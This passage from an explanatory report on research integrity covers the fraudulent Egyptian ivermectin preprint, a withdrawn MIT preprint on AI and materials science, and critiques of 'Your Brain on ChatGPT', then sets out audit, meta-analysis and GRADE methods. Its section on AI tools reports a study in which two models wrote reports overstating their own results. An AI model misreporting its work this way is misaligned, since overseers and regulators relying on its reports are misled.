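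The South African National Department of Health's *Rapid review of Ivermectin for prophylaxis of COVID-19*, dated 25 January 2021, rated the trial at high risk of bias because it was so poorly reported. That same month, South Africa's drug regulator opened a programme giving patients controlled access to ivermectin. The regulator later said that the studies behind the programme had been retracted (SAHPRA, 2022). The European Medicines Agency advised against using ivermectin outside trials, but Czechia and Slovakia had temporarily allowed it (EMA, 2021).

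The medical student Jack Lawrence found problems in a preprint on ivermectin for COVID-19 that was later retracted. His account, Grftr News' *Why Was a Major Study on Ivermectin for COVID-19 Just Retracted?*, describes an introduction copied largely from other people's work. The preprint linked to a data file on a site that charged $9 for access, and Lawrence paid and guessed the file's password, 1234. The numbers of deaths in the file did not match those in the paper. For mild and moderate cases under standard treatment, for example, the paper reported four deaths and the file had none.

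Lawrence passed the file to Nick Brown, a specialist in finding errors in numbers. *Some problems in the dataset of a large study of Ivermectin* (Brown, 2021) identified about 51 patients whose records were near-copies of other patients', including the misspelling "coguh". Another researcher, Kyle Sheldrick, looked at the last digits of about 250 blood results. Roughly 25 should have ended in a three, but only two or three did.

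Lawrence contacted Research Square, which withdrew the preprint the next day, 14 July 2021. The preprint had been online for eight months. The authors did not answer Lawrence's questions, and innocent explanations for the copied records are hard to find. South Africa ended its access programme in May 2022, ten months after the withdrawal, although it had approved no new patients since December 2021.

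### Two preprints about AI

In November 2024 an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) circulated a paper called *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described an experiment at an unnamed American company that had introduced an AI tool to its 1,018 materials scientists in random order. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Two leading MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the work, and newspapers reported it. The student posted it to arXiv in December.

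The Wall Street Journal later reported that in January 2025 a computer scientist with experience of materials research asked Acemoglu and Autor how the tool worked, and why he had never heard of a laboratory with such results. They could not answer his questions and took the matter to MIT. On 16 May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the source, reliability or validity of the data, and asked arXiv to withdraw the paper, which arXiv did within days. MIT cited privacy rules and did not publish its review's findings, so outsiders cannot learn which check exposed the problem.

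Someone could have checked the paper much earlier with a single phone call. Few companies employ a thousand materials scientists, so there were few to call, and an official at the right one could have said in confidence whether the experiment took place. Elgazzar's hospitals and Surgisphere's supposed clients could likewise have said whether the data attributed to them were real.

The other preprint, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, has a different kind of problem. Nataliya Kosmyna of the MIT Media Lab and her colleagues posted it on 10 June 2025. They used scalp electrodes to record the brain activity of 54 people writing essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. The ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions. In the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote their own essay, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups.

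Kosmyna told TIME that she released the paper before peer review because she feared that within six to eight months a policymaker would decide to bring ChatGPT into kindergartens. Her team warned readers that the results were preliminary. On its website, the team also asked journalists not to write that AI makes people "dumb", but many headlines still suggested that it does.

By the formula given earlier, the study, with 18 people per group, can reliably detect only differences of about 0.93 standard deviations or more. The gap in quoting was easily large enough to detect. The more alarming claim, that people who rely on ChatGPT build up a "cognitive debt", depends partly on a fourth session with only 18 participants. In that session, those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and those who had written unaided switched to ChatGPT. In The Conversation, Vitomir Kovanović and Rebecca Marrone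 pointed out that the unaided group had practised the task three times, while the former ChatGPT users were writing unaided for the first time. Practice alone could explain much of the difference.

In January 2026 Milan Stanković and colleagues published a longer comment on arXiv. They praised Kosmyna's team for collecting the data but criticised the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings, inconsistencies in the reported results and the difficulty of reproducing them. Kosmyna's team had posted a revised version at the end of December 2025.

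She had a sound reason to hurry, because schools were already adopting chatbots. But the study's participants were adults writing short essays, so it provides very little evidence about her worry, which was what ChatGPT does to five-year-olds. An urgent decision justifies releasing a study early only if the study is relevant to that decision.

### Why some faults surfaced sooner

| Paper | Public from | Detailed criticism published | Formal action |
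|---|---|---|---|
| French hydroxychloroquine study | 16 March 2020 | 24 March 2020 | Retracted December 2024 |
| Surgisphere, in the Lancet | 22 May 2020 | 28 May 2020 | Retracted 4 June 2020 |
| Elgazzar preprint | 13 November 2020 | 15 July 2021 | Withdrawn 14 July 2021 |
| *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* | December 2024 on arXiv | MIT's statement, 16 May 2025 | Withdrawn May 2025 |
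| *Your Brain on ChatGPT* | 10 June 2025 | June 2025, and in more detail in January 2026 | Revised December 2025 |

Journals retracted Surgisphere's papers quickly, partly because the papers had halted trials run by people with the skill and motive to check them. Studies of AI harm will get uneven scrutiny for the same reason. A company will pay experts to look for flaws in a paper linking its chatbot to injuries, but there may be nobody as motivated to check a paper that finds the chatbot harmless. Regulators and funders should therefore pay for checks on reassuring results too.

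The French case shows that quick criticism is not enough. Officials in Italy and the United States could have read Bik's critique before they decided, but no procedure required anyone to look for it. A regulator who plans to act on a preprint should first spend an hour searching for published objections and ask its authors to answer the serious ones.

### Checks that take a day or a week

A data audit can start with a day of checks on the data file itself. The auditor looks for duplicated rows, dates before the study began, suspiciously few missing values, and last digits that appear too often. In a chatbot study, she can also look for conversations dated before the feature being studied existed, or for model versions that the developer had not yet released at the time.

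The auditor should then ask for the original records behind a random sample. The 51 cloned patients Brown found were among 400 people with COVID-19 in the Egyptian file. If she had requested the hospital notes for 20 of the 400 at random, she would have had about a 94% chance of including at least one clone.

Some checks need only the published summary statistics. If a paper gives the mean and range of a measurement, the standard deviation cannot be much larger than the square root of (maximum − mean) × (mean − minimum). The Egyptian preprint reported hospital stays for one group with a mean of 18 days, a range of 9 to 25 and a standard deviation of 8. The limit is the square root of 7 × 9, or about 7.9. Allowing for rounding, the figures are possible only if most patients stayed close to either 9 or 25 days, which would be very strange.

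Rerunning the code is equally quick if the team has shared it. Somebody outside the team downloads the data and code onto a clean computer, runs the code and compares every number with the paper. In a study of AI, that person should use the saved outputs. *Research-grade AI* (Weech, 2026) summarises the largest recent test of this kind, by a project called SCORE that involved 865 researchers. From a sample of 600 social science papers, they could attempt to reproduce only 143, mainly because the data for the rest were unavailable. They got precisely the same results for 54% of the 143 and at least approximately the same results for 74%, so they could roughly confirm the numbers in about 18% of the full sample. The success rate was highest when the original team had shared both data and code.

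Code that runs can still contain a bad choice, such as dropping patients who died. An independent analyst can catch that in about a week if she receives the data and the question but not the answer, and writes her own analysis. If the data are confidential, she can work inside the company's or university's secure system. A contract signed before the study starts should guarantee her access. Surgisphere's co-authors learned only after publication that their auditors could not see the data. In another case, *Retraction Note* (Dabbous, El‑Sayed and colleagues, 2021) reports that editors asked for the raw data behind a COVID-19 drug trial and received several versions, none of which fully matched the paper.

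At least one of the two outsiders who read the paper before release should be a critic who expects the result to be wrong and knows the subject being studied. The MIT paper impressed economists, but the person who doubted it knew materials research. For a study of teenagers and chatbots, the critic might be a clinician.

Journals act more often on problems that critics make public. *Internet publicity of data problems in the bioscience literature*, a 2014 study by a scientist who had run an anonymous blog about suspicious papers, compared 274 papers whose problems he had described on the blog with 223 he had not got round to posting. Over 18 months, journals retracted the publicised papers 6.5 times as often and corrected them 7.7 times as often. He may have posted the clearest cases first, which would exaggerate the gap, but he used the same criteria for both groups.

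The team should keep a public log of corrections. Each entry should give the date, the error, who found it, and whether it changes the conclusion. For example, a reader pointed out that Brown's critique had treated the standard deviation of 8 as more exact than the paper's rounding allowed, and Brown added a dated note the next day. The team should also write to anyone who has pooled or cited the result in official advice, because they may not see the log. The researchers behind one review of ivermectin submitted it in August 2021 without knowing that Research Square had withdrawn the Egyptian preprint weeks earlier (*Correction*).

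### AI tools for checking and summarising

AI tools can speed up some of this work. In *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools*, Avis, Ball and colleagues (2026) tested three of them on research summaries that a team produces for the UK's Foreign Office, usually with six days of work. Ten researchers used the tools on 19 summaries between October 2024 and April 2025 and recorded their opinions.

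| Opinions about | Positive | Mixed | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 22% | 50% | 28% |
| Validity | 50% | 28% | 22% |
| Relevance | 22% | 56% | 22% |
| Ability to trace and confirm sources | 33% | 44% | 22% |
| Speed | 44% | 50% | 6% |

The researchers rated the tools "ideal" for four of the 19 summaries, and "superficial" or "no use" for 14. They found the tools most helpful for getting to know a topic and least helpful for judging sources or writing. One tool favoured well-cited papers from richer countries, which would be a serious weakness when searching for harms that few people have studied.

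This is modest evidence. The pilot collected opinions and did not time anyone or compare the summaries with ones written without AI. The researchers were also not allowed to upload documents, which rules out much of what such tools do well. The results came out in May 2026, 13 months after testing ended, so they describe tools that are now old. Avis and colleagues give an example of how fast such findings age. Two researchers reported that two-thirds of the papers ChatGPT found for them in 2023 did not exist, and advised against using it. Two years later, they repeated the test with ChatGPT's Deep Research tool and strongly recommended it.

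Newer models can do far more, but their reports on their own work still need checking. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method of training AI as good as a recent human one. One achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and the other 2%, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. A regulator who read only those reports would have been misled, although the experiment logs contained the true figures.

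Using AI to look for faults is therefore safer than using it to write conclusions. If a model wrongly flags a row as duplicated, someone wastes a minute checking it, but if it wrongly writes that a chatbot is safe, the error may go straight into a policy paper. Rerunning shared code suits AI particularly well because anyone can compare the output with the published number. Weech reports that several organisations are building tools to do this automatically.

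The Norwegian Institute of Public Health has reason to want such help. During the pandemic, officials needed to know within a week whether to close schools, but a full review of the evidence took one to two years (*From COVID Crisis to ChatGPT*).

### How pooling can spread a bad study

The pooled estimates described in the previous section come from a meta-analysis. The simplest form weights each study by 1 divided by the square of its standard error. For deaths, reviewers usually average the logarithm of the risk ratio. The risk ratio is the death rate with the treatment divided by the death rate without it.

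The Egyptian preprint distorted several of these averages. In January 2021 Andrew Hill of the University of Liverpool presented an interim analysis in which ivermectin cut deaths by 83%, according to NEJM (2021). A journal published the full analysis on 6 July, eight days before the preprint was withdrawn. Retraction Watch's *Ivermectin meta-analysis to be retracted, revised, say authors* (2021) reports that Hill's team decided within a month to retract the analysis and submit a corrected version.

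The corrected analysis, *Ivermectin for COVID-19* (2022), gives a risk ratio of 0.08 for the suspect trial, with a 95% range of 0.02 to 0.35. For the trials at low risk of bias, the ratio was 0.96, with a range of 0.56 to 1.66, which means little or no benefit. If a reviewer pools these two results as if each came from a single study, the suspect trial gets only 13% of the weight but lowers the ratio from 0.96 to 0.70, so a drug with no demonstrated benefit seems to prevent three deaths in ten. With the other common method, which gave the 54-patient steroid preprint so much influence, the suspect trial gets 46% of the weight and lowers the ratio to 0.30. Both pooled ratios have wide margins of error, but readers tend to remember the central figure.

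Reviewers miss fraud like this because they normally take only a few totals from each paper, and the totals didn't show the duplicated patients that were obvious in the spreadsheet. The standard forms for rating risk of bias also cover how researchers ran a trial and assume that it took place. In September 2021 Lawrence, Brown, Sheldrick and two colleagues argued in Nature Medicine that reviewers should request the data on individual patients and leave out studies whose authors refuse.

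Excluding every study whose data cannot be independently checked would have removed most of SCORE's 600 papers, and honest researchers often cannot share private data. A reviewer can instead publish two estimates, one from all the studies and one from only those whose data someone independent has checked. If the two disagree, policymakers should rely on the second. The reviewer should also recalculate the average with each study removed in turn, which takes minutes and shows whether the conclusion depends on a single paper.

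Missing studies distort the average too. Weech describes a search for the results of more than 5,000 hypotheses that economists had registered before running experiments. Eight or nine years later, the search found results for only 42%. Retracted studies also stay in the averages. Prescrire International cites an analysis that found 61 reviews in leading journals that had pooled at least one retracted study.

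### Rating certainty with GRADE

Reviewers in medicine commonly use a system called GRADE to say how far they trust a body of evidence. Randomised trials start at "high" and observational studies at "low". Reviewers lower the rating for five reasons:

- risk of bias in the studies
- results that disagree with one another
- indirectness, when the people, product or outcome studied differ from those the decision concerns
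- imprecision, meaning a wide margin of error
- signs that unfavourable results have gone unpublished

They can raise the rating of observational studies if, for example, the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

| Rating | What it means | Standard wording |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect is close to the estimate | "increases loneliness" |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate | "probably increases loneliness" |
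| Low | The true effect may be substantially different | "may increase loneliness" |
| Very low | The true effect is likely to be substantially different | "the evidence is very uncertain" |

Indirectness will be the most common problem with evidence on AI. Evidence from a good trial of a chatbot should usually lose one level of certainty if the developer has since replaced that chatbot, unless the feature that matters is unchanged.

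GRADE cannot detect invented data, but a cautious rating limits the damage. The review that unknowingly included the Egyptian preprint had already rated the certainty of its evidence as low or very low, so readers had less reason to rely on it.

### Living reviews and the International AI Safety Report

A living review is a systematic summary that its authors update as new studies appear. The reviewers who pooled drug trials with and without preprints, described in the previous section, searched for new ones every day. For a review of chatbots and loneliness, a monthly search would probably be enough. Its authors should set in advance the schedule, the rule for removing withdrawn studies, and the size of change that would alter the conclusion. They should also say when they will stop updating the review, because readers may otherwise assume it is current when it is a year out of date.

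The South African National Department of Health's *Rapid review of Ivermectin for COVID-19* (2021) opens with a table listing the date, reviewers' initials and recommendation for each version. The 25 January entry reports "insufficient evidence to support routine use" and suggests using the drug only in trials. The 18 June and 30 July entries read "As before". The advice did not change after the largest trial was withdrawn, because it had never depended on that trial.

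The International AI Safety Report covers a much wider field and does not pool numbers. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. In between, its authors published two short "Key Updates" because they judged that AI was changing too fast for one report a year. The October 2025 update covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. It reported, for example, that several developers had released models with stronger safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The November update covered technical safeguards and how companies manage risk.

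The updates get important news to governments months early. But each covers one theme, so readers of the first edition could not tell from them which of its other statements were out of date. A dated list of the main conclusions, with a certainty rating for each and a note of any change, would fix this in a few pages.

### Wording an interim finding

A policymaker needs to know what the evidence suggests, how sure the researchers are and when they will know more. Suppose the trial of a chatbot's memory feature planned earlier finishes on time, and people who kept the feature score 0.25 standard deviations higher for loneliness than people who switched it off. A notice could read:

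> **Interim finding, version 1, 16 April 2027.** Keeping the memory feature on may make regular users slightly lonelier (low certainty). In a four-week randomised trial of about 540 adults, those who kept it on scored 0.25 standard deviations higher for loneliness than those who had it off (95% range 0.13 to 0.37). This means a randomly chosen person with the feature on would be lonelier than a randomly chosen person with it off about 57% of the time. Participants knew which group they were in, and all were volunteers from a research panel. The trial did not include teenagers and cannot show effects beyond four weeks. Journal peer review is not finished. The next version is due on 14 May, or sooner if anyone finds an error that changes the result.

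The rating starts at "high" because the team randomly assigned participants to groups. It drops one level because participants who knew their group might have answered the questionnaire differently, and another because panel volunteers may differ from ordinary users. The word "may" in the opening sentence therefore has a fixed meaning tied to this rating, and is not just a sign of the author's caution.

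The notice makes no recommendation on whether to switch the feature off for everyone. That decision depends on the losses from a false alarm and from a missed harm, which the regulator has to weigh. If she asks for advice, the researchers should give it in a separate document, so that a dispute about policy does not become a dispute about the result.
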